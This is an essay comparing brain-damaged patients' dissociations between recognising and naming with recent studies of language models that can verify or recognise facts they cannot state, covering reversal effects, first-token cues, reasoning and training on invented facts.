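*How object naming dissociates from repetition and comprehension impairments* (2026) reports that 37% of 358 stroke patients who had trouble repeating or understanding language could name objects normally, though most of these were mild cases. Among the 131 patients with the most severe problems, 93% also had trouble with naming, as did 96% of those who were worst at understanding single words. So people rarely keep the ability to name things after a severe loss of word comprehension. The milder cases are harder to interpret, partly because the group includes people who understood everything but could not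 repeat it.

### Recall and recognition after damage to the hippocampus

The patients described so far had trouble with words they had learnt long before their illness. Memory for recent experience can also be impaired, by damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is needed for forming new memories of events. Some patients with this damage cannot recall what they have just seen but can recognise it quite well.

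The most studied of them is a man known as Jon. He was born after 26 weeks of pregnancy, weighed less than a kilogram and had severe breathing problems. His hippocampi are both about half the normal size, while the surrounding tissue looks healthy, according to *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*. He has an above-average IQ of 114, went to an ordinary school and learnt the facts taught there. But he forgets television programmes he has just watched, and usually cannot give a detailed account of his day. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he scored normally on some recognition tests but very poorly on recall. *Episodic memory development*, a 2024 review, reports that other people with similar early damage also often match healthy people on recognition tests.

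Psychologists often divide recognition into recollection, which brings back details of the original event, and familiarity, the sense of having met something before. *Subjective Experience of Episodic Memory and Metacognition* concludes that Jon relies on familiarity. He sometimes said he remembered seeing an item, but the reasons he gave included no real details of the occasion. He also did worse than healthy people on tasks where recollection usually helps, such as remembering actions he had carried out.

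This limits what Jon's recognition shows about storage. If he correctly recognises a word from a list, some trace of having seen it must remain in his memory. But that trace may record only that the word is familiar, and the details he would need to describe the event may not be stored at all.

His case could be unusual because his brain developed with the damage already present. The patient YR had normal memory until she damaged her hippocampus as an adult. Holdstock, Mayes and colleagues (2002) found that her recall of objects was clearly poor, but that she could choose the object she had seen as well as healthy people could. The result was the same when they made the choice harder than the recall task for healthy people, so it's unlikely that YR did better at recognition just because it was easier. However, she did badly when she had to say whether she had seen each object, one at a time,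 and the wrong objects looked very similar to the right ones. Being able to compare the options side by side seems to have helped her.

However, Manns, Squire and colleagues (2003) found in *Recognition Memory and the Human Hippocampus* that seven patients with damage thought to be mostly limited to the hippocampal region did poorly on three standard recognition tests. The damage affected familiarity about as much as recollection. Squire's group has found similar problems with recall and recognition in several other studies.

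Both sides agree that hippocampal damage can severely impair recall, but researchers have not settled how much recognition depends on the hippocampus. Early damage could explain why Jon differs from the Squire group's patients, but not why YR does. The patients may also have damage outside the hippocampus that brain scans do not reveal. A few striking cases are not enough to show what happens in most patients.

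### Gestures

People with apraxia have trouble performing skilled movements they have learnt, such as using a hammer, even though they are not paralysed. Some theories hold that recognising an action means silently performing it. If so, people with apraxia should also have trouble recognising other people's actions.

*Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* describes a patient, AA, who made errors when he used objects, mimed their use or copied someone else's gestures. He often put his hand or fingers in the wrong position. But he could tell meaningful gestures from meaningless ones and match gestures to the right tools.

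AA's recognition tests may have been too easy to detect the problem, as the paper acknowledges. The wrong options usually showed a different action, while his mistakes were in the position and timing of the right action. Someone can tell hammering from sawing without knowing exactly how to hold a hammer. According to the paper, though, not all of the tests had this weakness.

Negri and colleagues (2007) tested 37 stroke patients with the same set of common objects. Across the group, patients who had more trouble using the objects also tended to have more trouble recognising the matching gestures, but some individuals were much better at one than the other. The paper on AA cites their study for cases opposite to his, in which patients could perform actions but not recognise them. *The Representation of Objects in Apraxia* lists many other studies in which the two problems occurred together.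 It seems that recognising an action does not require being able to perform it, but that damage often affects both abilities, perhaps because they depend on neighbouring parts of the brain.

### Words that people recall but do not recognise

Healthy people can also recall something they have failed to recognise. In Tulving and Thomson's (1973) *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*, people studied a list of target words they knew they would have to remember, each paired with a weakly related word, such as "COLD" with "ground". They then saw new words strongly related to the targets, such as "hot", and wrote down whatever came to mind. Many wrote "cold". The researchers then asked them to mark any words they had written that were also on the original list, and they recognised only about a quarter of the targets. But when they saw the original partners, such as "ground",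 they recalled about 60% of the targets.

Tulving and Thomson explained this with the principle of encoding specificity, which holds that a cue works if it matches the way a person stored the memory. People who had learnt "COLD" as something to do with the ground had not stored the word on its own, or as the opposite of "hot", so "ground" was a better cue for them than the word "cold" itself. The item on a recognition test is also a cue, and it may not be the best one, so recognition does not directly show what someone has stored.

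Some psychologists objected that the people in the experiment had stored one meaning of the word and did not recognise it because it now had another. Reder, Anderson and Bjork (1974) found that the effect was strong for common words, which tend to have several meanings, but largely disappeared for rare ones. This makes the result less strange, but a failed recognition test is still poor evidence that someone has stored nothing. The experiment also tested memory for seeing a word on a particular list, and everyone in it knew the word "cold" throughout.

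### Telling an access failure from a storage failure

When a patient can neither name nor recognise something, there may be no obvious sign that knowledge of it is still stored. Warrington and Shallice (1979), in *Semantic Access Dyslexia*, described a patient whose difficulties with written words seemed to come from poor access rather than lost knowledge. They and their colleagues later developed several ways to distinguish the two.

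| Test | If access has failed | If the knowledge is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same items again | Different items fail each time | The same items fail |
| Give a helpful cue | Performance improves | Little or no change |
| Compare common and rare words | Little difference | Rare words are much worse |
| Leave a longer pause between questions | Performance improves | Little or no change |

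If a patient can't find a word on Monday but finds it on Tuesday, the word was presumably still stored on Monday, and a cue can't bring back a word that is no longer stored. Common words may survive damage better because people have learnt them more thoroughly, while a problem with access could affect common and rare words alike. The pause matters because in some patients, access seems to need time to recover after each use. Warrington and McCarthy (1983) described a woman, VER, who had trouble matching spoken words to objects but did better with longer pauses between questions. Matching words to objects is a recognition test, so access problems can impair recognition too.

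Some conditions fit these descriptions quite well. According to *Naming and Knowing Revisited*, people who have had a stroke may call a dog a "doll" on one occasion and name it correctly on the next. Mistakes are usually more consistent in dementias that gradually destroy knowledge of what things are.

Rapp and Caramazza (1993), in *On the Distinction between Deficits of Access and Deficits of Storage*, argued that the tests lack a clear theory. We can only predict what an access failure will look like if we have an account of how people store and retrieve words, and different accounts lead to different predictions. For example, a partly damaged memory could work on some days and not on others, or be too weak to use alone but strong enough to use with a cue. Rapp and Caramazza also noted that many patients show a mixture of the two patterns, which the criteria do not explain.

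Consistency between sessions is hard to interpret because some words are easier to find than others. Suppose a patient names 60% of pictures in each of two sessions. If every picture has the same 60% chance each time, the patient will name 36% twice and miss 16% twice, so the results will match for 52% of the pictures. Suppose instead that half of the words are easy to find, with a 90% chance each time, and the other half are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60%, but the results will match for 70% of the pictures. The patient will look more consistent, even though every word is still in memory and has some chance of coming back. Researchers therefore need to test each item several times and take its difficulty into account.

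The tests do not all apply to language models in the same way. A model using greedy decoding normally gives the same answer to a repeated question, so consistency would mean very little unless the researcher changed the wording. A longer pause between separate questions should make no difference. Cues and word frequency have closer equivalents, and later experiments on models use both.

### What a dissociation can prove

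RGB could understand words that he could not say. This dissociation between understanding and naming does not by itself show that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind, because one task may be harder than the other. Suppose that both depend on the same system, and that naming requires the system to work at 70% of its normal strength, while matching a word to a picture requires only 40%. Damage that leaves the system at 60% will impair naming but not matching. Healthy people may score close to 100% on both tasks, so the difference in difficulty may not be visible in their scores.

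A double dissociation deals with this objection. If one patient can match but not name, and another can name but not match, the difference can't come only from naming being harder. Reverse cases, such as people who can perform gestures they do not recognise, are so important for this reason. For YR, the researchers instead dealt with the problem by making recognition the harder task.

Even a double dissociation between recognising and producing does not show that people have two separate stores of knowledge. People with pure word deafness can speak, read and write, but cannot understand what they hear, because brain damage has affected how they process speech sounds. Someone with anomia may instead understand words but be unable to say them. Both patients could have a single intact store of word meanings, with damage to the route into it in pure word deafness and to the route out of it in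 anomia.

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, questioned whether a double dissociation requires separate parts for the two abilities. He damaged an artificial neural network that had learnt to pronounce written words by way of their meanings. No part of the network was only for concrete words, such as "post", or only for abstract words, such as "past". Damage to one set of connections still affected abstract words more, while severe damage to another set affected concrete words more.

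The difference came from the training data, in which concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones. For concrete words, the network therefore relied more on a set of connections that fed its first attempt at a meaning back into it and corrected any errors. When Plaut damaged these connections, the network's reading of concrete words declined most. The network had different pathways, but it used both for both kinds of word. Someone looking only at the effects of the damage could therefore easily infer the wrong internal structure. The experiment was on reading, and it does not show that recognition and production share a single system in people.

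Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size in the same place that differed only in which connections were randomly chosen for damage. Most had similar effects, but a few produced unusually large differences in performance between the two kinds of word, sometimes in opposite directions. A researcher who saw only two extreme cases with opposite effects might have mistaken them for a genuine double dissociation. Neurologists face this problem whenever they study a patient because the case is striking, since they cannot repeat the same stroke in the same brain.

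## How often do models recognise facts that they cannot state?

Researchers can ask a language model about thousands of facts and repeat each question as often as they like. Calderon and colleagues did this with 13 models from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They wanted to find out how many of the models' errors involve facts the model had not stored ("empty shelves") and how many involve facts it had stored but could not access ("lost keys").

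### Ten tasks for each fact

One fact in the WikiProfile benchmark is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The benchmark has ten tasks for this fact. Two supply the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name, including the year, the city and the names of the other three founders. In one of these the model completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name. Four more tasks are questions without the passage. The model has to name the bassist in two of them, which are worded differently, and the band Paterson formed in the other two, which are reverse questions. The last four tasks repeat these questions with four answer options each.

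Each model did every task eight times, and another model marked the answers right or wrong, setting aside any that were too vague to grade. A model passes a task if more than half of its graded answers are right. Calderon and colleagues call a fact "encoded" if the model passes at least one of the two tasks that supply the source text, and "known" if it passes all four bare questions.

Models did the encoding tasks without written reasoning ("thinking") and answered the bare questions both with and without it. The combinations give five profiles, and the table shows the share of facts in each for four of the models.

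| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
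| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%, but they could not directly recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. Even with thinking, they failed to recall 11% and 12%. By this measure, most of these models' remaining errors are failures to access facts they have encoded.

The encoding tasks test generation with a lot of context, so a fact that is encoded but not known is not quite a recognition-only item. The multiple-choice tasks test recognition directly, and their most interesting result is about reverse questions.

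### How the definitions affect the gap

The two definitions set very different standards. Suppose a model has an 85% chance of passing each task, with or without the source text, and that the results are independent. It will pass at least one of two tasks 98% of the time, but all of another four only 52% of the time. This would look like a large recall problem, even though all six tasks were equally easy for the model. Results for the same fact are surely not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but the gap still depends partly on how many questions the researchers ask.

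Calderon and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately, arguing that reproducing a fact once is enough to show that the model has stored it, while someone who knows a fact should be able to state it however the question is put. Their choice is reasonable, but it makes the headline figure easy to misread. By the full definition, GPT-5 failed to directly recall about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but on the two direct questions alone it failed on 17%. So about half of the facts it failed to recall by the full definition are ones it could state in one direction.

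The wording of the questions seems to matter less. Calderon and colleagues compared results for the two wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences. However, comparing overall results could miss cases where a model gets different facts right with each wording.

They also conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores more than what it can recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% of all facts in the 1B model to 23% in the 27B model, while the share of all facts that a model has encoded but can't directly recall rises to 40%. But larger models have encoded far more facts, so they have more to fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall rises from about 6% in the 1B model to 24%, 37% and 47% in the larger ones, so larger models in this family are also much better at recalling what they have stored.

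### Rare facts

Language models have long done worse on rare facts, and researchers usually attributed this to a limit on how much a model can store. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages they used with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones it had encoded, a gap of 21 points. The other strong models show the same pattern, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty with rare facts is now recall.

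This correctly describes where most of the errors are, but it doesn't show that rarity has stopped affecting storage. Encoding rates this close to 100% leave room for only a small gap between rare and popular facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode rare facts 11 times as often as popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), but it failed to recall encoded facts only 2.4 times as often when they were rare (36.7% against 15.4%).

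### Does the source passage give the answer away?

The case for lost keys depends on the two tasks that supply the source text. If a model can infer the missing name from the passage, passing doesn't show that it had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by choosing answers that are hard to guess from the text and by switching reasoning off. The results for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, support them. It encoded only 14% of the facts, so a basic ability to continue a passage is not enough to pass. But GPT-5 can presumably infer much more from the same passage. A stricter control would use passages about invented people, or about events after the model's training, where any success would have to come from inference.

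Partial storage is harder to rule out. The passage about Love and Money narrows the possible bassists by giving a year, a city and three colleagues. A model that has stored only a loose link between Paterson and the Glasgow music of the 1980s might produce his name with these cues but not from the question alone. Calderon and colleagues would count this as a recall failure, but the stored memory could also be too weak to use without help. Rapp and Caramazza raised the same problem about patients who improve with a cue.

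Calderon and colleagues accept that their results may also not apply beyond Wikipedia, which covers fairly prominent facts and which developers are likely to favour when choosing training data. The 2,150 facts had also passed a strict filter, which discarded a fact if any of its questions had more than one possible answer. Models may have stored a much smaller share of the facts in a domain such as virology, where much of the knowledge is in specialist papers or laboratory practice.

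### The reversal curse

Much of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from reverse questions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to answer when the question starts from B. They trained models on facts about made-up celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description, a model was no more likely to produce Barrington's name than a random word.

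The effect is much milder for real facts, probably because many of them appear in both orders in the training data. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse questions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem's persistence to Zipf's law, under which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. Many facts may therefore never appear the other way round, even in trillions of tokens. How a model is trained also matters. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which was trained to fill in gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversed task where Llama scored 0%.

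Without options, all but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. When Calderon and colleagues gave the models options, nine did better on reverse questions and the other four did about equally well on both. They reason that a model without the link from B to A should struggle in both formats. In a summary of the work from August 2026, they therefore call the reversal curse a recall problem.

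Blind guessing can't explain this result. The researchers shuffled the options across the eight attempts, and a model that guessed would pass both wordings for fewer than one fact in 1,000. But a model could still eliminate some options. The reverse question about Love and Money mentions Friends Again, which is also one of the four options, so a model can rule it out without knowing anything about Paterson. If reverse questions often have distractors like this, they could be easier for reasons unrelated to memory.

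A model could also answer a reverse question using only the forward link. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can start from the band's name and retrieve its founders, in the same order as Wikipedia. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, provide good evidence that models do something like this. They trained six open models on the invented celebrities, with the name first in some facts and the description first in others, and then tested them with and without options. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

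| Order in training | Question asks for | Open answer | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| Name first | Name | 2.7% | 78.3% |
| Description first | Description | 4.9% | 28.1% |
| Description first | Name | 86.1% | 31.4% |

The scores for open answers measure how many of the reference answer's words appear in the response. The first two rows match the results from WikiProfile: the curse is severe in open answers but absent when the model is given options. The last row is stranger, because Llama 3 8B could generate answers that it couldn't recognise. It could usually produce the right name from a description, but when it had to pick the same name from a list, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

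Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards starting from names. They asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. Most of these facts began with a name, even when the training sentences had begun with the description. In one case, the training text named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of the first underwater symphony, but the model started from another name on the list, Xavier Pendleton, wrote that he had composed it, and chose him. Starting from the listed names doesn't help if the model can only recall the name from the description.

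This supports part of what Calderon and colleagues claim. A model that picks "Love and Money" correctly has probably stored the link between the band and Paterson, so it fails the open question because it can't retrieve that link. But they also say that models are aware of the link in both directions. That doesn't follow, because the list gives the model the band's name and lets it go from the band to Paterson, the direction it learnt.

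### Supplying the first token of the answer

A whole passage or a list of options helps a model a lot. Sok and colleagues gave their 16 open models only the first token of the right answer. This corrected 40 to 50% of the errors on answers of two or more tokens in 13 of the models, and a smaller share in the three weakest. It also made some answers wrong that had been right without it, though in Llama 3.1 70B this happened to only 4.2% of them.

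The cue helped less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, than in English, where that token usually covers more of the answer. This suggests that the cue helps partly because it gives away some of the answer.

Two of the controls used a wrong first token. A random token lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 points. The other control, tested in two Llama models, used the most probable wrong token, which usually began an answer of the right kind, such as London instead of Paris. This lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. So the benefit depends on having the right token. But we would expect this result even if the model had stored nothing about the answer, because the right token reveals part of the answer and a wrong one steers the model away from it.

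The third control deals with this better. Sok and colleagues paired questions with the same type of answer, then tried each question once with the first token of its own answer and once with the first token of its partner's. A question whose answer is Paris might get "P" the first time and the "L" of London the second. They used only questions where the right token was not among the model's own likely candidates, and they compared tokens to which the model had given similar probabilities. If the cue were only a hint, the model should be equally confident in what it writes after either token. The four models they tested were more confident after the right token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

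This is good evidence that the models had stored something about some of these answers, but the effect isn't large. If a model either recognised the right start of an answer or had no preference, these figures would mean that it recognised between a fifth and a third of the right starts. The figures also come from the hardest cases. For about two fifths of the errors in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the right start was already among the model's likely candidates, and the cue only had to make it the most likely one.

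A model may recognise the right first character of an answer but be unable to find it without help. Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B generate 36 answers to each question, one starting with each letter and digit. At least one of the 36 was right for 64% of the questions, but choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. The model's confidence was usually higher after the right first character than after most of the others, but not higher than after its own wrong first choice. As in a multiple-choice test, success depends on the wrong options, and the hardest one here was the model's own first choice.

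When Llama 3.1 8B was allowed to reason and given 16 attempts, it reached the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. This differs from the test that Calderon and colleagues use for encoded facts, which requires a model to use the source text without any reasoning, although Sok and colleagues describe the two as the same. Both the cue and the reasoning may work better on easier questions, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the model had stored these answers.

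### Why thinking helps with recall

Reasoning is still the more practical aid, because nobody needs to have the answer already. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not directly recall, and at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

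Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why reasoning helps a model answer questions such as where Oasis played their first gig. Reasoning might only make the answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer, for example from the facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Or it might help the model retrieve a fact it has stored.

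Calderon and colleagues rule out the first explanation for most of the models trained to reason, because reasoning made these models right more consistently, not just more likely to be right once in eight attempts. (In most of the Gemma models, which reason only when prompted to, answers became less consistent.) Inference is harder to exclude. They point out that the questions need only one step and that reasoning mainly helps with encoded facts, but they accept that a model which has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. The comparison between encoded and unencoded facts is also uneven, because GPT-5 could already state many of the encoded but unknown facts in one direction, so those facts needed only a small improvement to count as known.

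Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested the effect of reasoning more directly. They used three models that can run with reasoning on or off and sampled up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 short factual questions. With reasoning on, the models were consistently more likely to produce the right answer at least once, and in some cases almost twice as likely. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones, although the set they checked included only about 100 complex questions.

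They then replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This text contains no information, but accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so some of the benefit seems to come from the extra computation of processing more tokens. Repeating the sentence never helped as much as real reasoning, and on one set, results got worse beyond about 2,000 tokens.

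Most of the remaining benefit seems to come from related facts that the model writes down as it reasons. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that repeated the question or stated the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning off. With this short list, the model recovered most of the improvement. But they removed a mention of the answer only if it was explicitly linked to the question, so the right name could still appear in the list in another context. In those cases, the model may have recognised the answer in the list instead of recalling it.

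The facts a model writes down can also be false. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a model that could search the web, and found that when the reasoning contained false facts, the final answer was often wrong too. The false facts may have caused some of these errors, but a model that knows little about a subject is also more likely to get both the related facts and the answer wrong.

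## How does training open and close the gap?

When a finished model recognises a fact that it can't state, we rarely know how often that fact appeared in its training data. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on invented facts, such as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari, and testing recognition and generation after every pass through the training data. They then trained the models on other material, or changed the facts, and tested the models again.

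### The facts and the scores

They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to invent 25 facts in each of six categories (politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias) and to write ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They then fine-tuned (further trained) eight open models, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families.

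The model had three tasks. In generation, it had to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari. In verification, it had to accept Hoibalbali as the right answer, and in corrupted verification, it had to reject a wrong pairing. None of these questions appeared in training.

The score for generation, U_G, is the average probability that the model gives the right answer. The score for verification depends on α, the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

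U_V = (1 − α) × P(accepts a right answer) + α × P(rejects a wrong answer)

If only one proposal in ten is wrong, a model that accepts everything will score 0.9 without knowing anything. Davidson and colleagues therefore also define a corrected score, which subtracts what a model would get by always giving the likelier verdict:

U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

In this example, a model that scores 0.92 has gained only 0.02 from its knowledge. Their main results use equal weights for right and wrong proposals (α = 0.5).

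### Verification comes first

All eight models learnt to verify the facts before they could state them, and this order held in nearly every category. For part of training, a model could verify facts well above chance but state almost none of them. The gap then narrowed as the models learnt to state more of the facts. This happened sooner in the larger models, and the smaller Phi-4 model still had a gap when training ended.

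The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text, could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. This isn't surprising, since most of the tokens in a sentence about Hoibalbali are ordinary words such as "disease" and "cured". A developer who watches only the loss can't tell whether a model can state a fact yet.

The wrong pairings may have made verification too easy because they join an invented name to a real one, such as Hoibalbali as the cure for malaria. Davidson and colleagues chose real names because they thought there was no definite answer to whether an imaginary drug cures another imaginary disease. But a model could pass both verification tasks without learning which drug goes with which disease. It could accept any pair of names that were both familiar from the new sentences, and reject any pair that included a disease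 from its earlier training. Some of the early success could therefore come from familiarity alone, as with the patient Jon. A harder test would teach the model several invented drugs and diseases and then mix up the pairs.

### Training on something else

To test how well the facts were retained, the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. They started either as soon as a model had learnt the invented facts or after 3, 6 or 12 more passes through them. Generation collapsed in every model. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in the larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts.

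So a model that has stopped stating a fact may still have stored something about it. However, half of the verification score comes from rejecting pairs such as Hoibalbali and malaria, which a model can do using what it knew about malaria before the experiment. Training on Wikipedia is unlikely to damage that knowledge. Relearning might be a better test, as it was for people in the experiments of Nelson and colleagues. If a model needs fewer sentences to relearn the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari than to learn a new fact of the same kind, some trace of the old fact must have survived.

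### Old and new answers together

In the third phase, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to each fact in all ten sentences and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked to verify the answers, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong, and news about real changes often doesn't either. An article about a new prime minister may not mention the previous one. A model could therefore keep both answers, and might confirm an outdated fact when a user asks "Is it true that…?"

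Accepting both answers isn't always a mistake, though. One training sentence says that "a cure" for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali, and a disease can have two cures. The result is more worrying for facts that allow only one answer at a time, such as who holds an office.

The researchers used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US song chart, to look for the same effect in commercial models. Only one song can hold each rank in a given week. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting a song that had held the rank in a nearby week than at rejecting another song from the top ten. The odds of a correct rejection were about 40% lower for songs from nearby weeks, and the effect was strongest for songs from one week earlier or later.

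This looks more like confusion between similar facts than a failed update, because a new chart doesn't change what was number one in earlier weeks. Gemini 3 Flash also confused a week with the following week about as often as with the previous one, but GPT-5.4 more often confused it with an earlier week.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control what Google's and OpenAI's models learn from, so they compared facts that probably receive different amounts of coverage. From each year between 2002 and 2024, they sampled 100 closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, 50 NBA basketball scores and 40 sets of winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. They expected share prices to have the most coverage and lottery numbers the least, and recent events to have more than old ones.

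The results fall into three regimes. With very little coverage, models can neither state nor verify a fact. With more coverage, they can verify it but often can't state it, and with plenty they can do both. Models reached the third regime earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated half of the scores correctly, accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

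The gaps reported for these models are the differences between U_V and U_G, with no correction for guessing. The last column of this table shows how often a model would give the right verdict if it knew only the facts it could state and guessed at random on the rest. The figures are averages over the three kinds of fact.

| Model | Facts stated correctly | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts expected with guessing |
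|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

On average, then, guessing could explain the whole gap. It could also explain why the gap is larger in the smaller models, since a model that can state fewer facts has more left to guess on. Davidson and colleagues instead attribute the larger gap to distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). But guessing doesn't fully explain some individual gaps. For the NBA games from around 2013, it predicts 75% correct verdicts, and GPT-5.4 gave 84%. Nano's score of 39% also suggests that blind guessing doesn't describe every model well.

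Even a gap that remains after this correction may not come from differences in coverage, which the researchers inferred rather than measured. The three kinds of fact also differ in how much a model has to produce, from a single price to six lottery numbers, and in how close the false versions are to the true ones. The wrong basketball scores were off by up to ten points, so a model with a rough memory of a game could reject many of them without knowing the exact score. The two smaller GPT models often refused to state lottery numbers, but no model refused to verify a fact, so some of the smaller models' failures in generation came from caution.

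Some verdicts had little to do with memory. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the lottery numbers because it reasoned that exact statements in prompts like this are usually accurate. In another, it concluded that the numbers were probably made up to test it.

More reasoning didn't help these models state the facts. GPT-5.4 stayed at 45% when its reasoning effort was raised from low to medium, and it became more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. Calderon and colleagues found much larger benefits on Wikipedia facts, but they compared reasoning with no reasoning. Thinking of related facts may also help more with recalling a band than a closing price.

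Davidson and colleagues use the three regimes to explain why an earlier study found no gap for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a widely used set of factual questions. They suggest that the models had seen those facts often enough for generation to become as accurate as recognition. This is plausible, but it needs testing on rarer facts with the same models.

### Memorised biographies

How often a model sees a fact is only part of what matters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed that a model can memorise a text almost perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on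 the other half.

When trained on one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy if they were given the preceding text. But a model with 124 million parameters answered only 9.7% of the questions about people in the test half. Most of its correct answers were dates of birth, which always came right after the name in the biographies. Larger models and more than 1,000 passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem.

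Varying the biographies did. These are the results for the same small model:

| Biographies in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five per person, with new wording in the same order | 41% |
| Five per person, with the same sentences shuffled | 70% |
| Five per person, with new wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained activation probes to predict each detail at different points in a biography. When every person had a single biography, the employer probe's accuracy stayed at about 2% after the name and jumped to nearly 100% just before the text named the company. So the model had linked the employer to the preceding details, such as the date of birth and university, and not to the person. With five varied biographies per person, the probe was almost always right as soon as the name appeared.

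This is similar to Tulving and Thomson's finding that people recalled "COLD" better from "ground" than from a cue they had not used when learning it. It also complicates the results of Calderon and colleagues, who count a fact as encoded if a model can produce it from the surrounding Wikipedia text. The models trained on one biography per person would pass that test easily, but they would not reliably answer questions that gave only the person's name, even after fine-tuning. Some facts that seem encoded but inaccessible might therefore require new training, not just a better prompt.

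The failure also depends on when a model first sees questions. Allen-Zhu and Li got 86.6% accuracy with one biography per person when they mixed questions about half of the people into the training from the start. Accuracy on people with only one biography also rose, from 4.4% to 86.8%, when they added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each. Adding ordinary encyclopaedia text and books instead didn't have this effect. So the number of exposures a model needs before it can state a fact depends partly on what it has learnt about similar facts.

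### Does varied wording help larger models?

These experiments used small models and very artificial text. Later work mostly confirms that variation helps, but how much it helps depends on the training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) used no invented text. It followed the open model OLMo through its original training and found that the more often a fact appeared in the data, the more likely the model was to recall it. Recall improved gradually with frequency, with no sharp threshold that applied to every fact.

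*Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) found that accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases of each fact and began to level off at about three. The variation may not have to change the words. In *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), changes in formatting alone, such as extra spaces, raised the share of exactly right answers about invented biographies from 7.1% to 24.3%, an improvement that reordering the facts can't explain.

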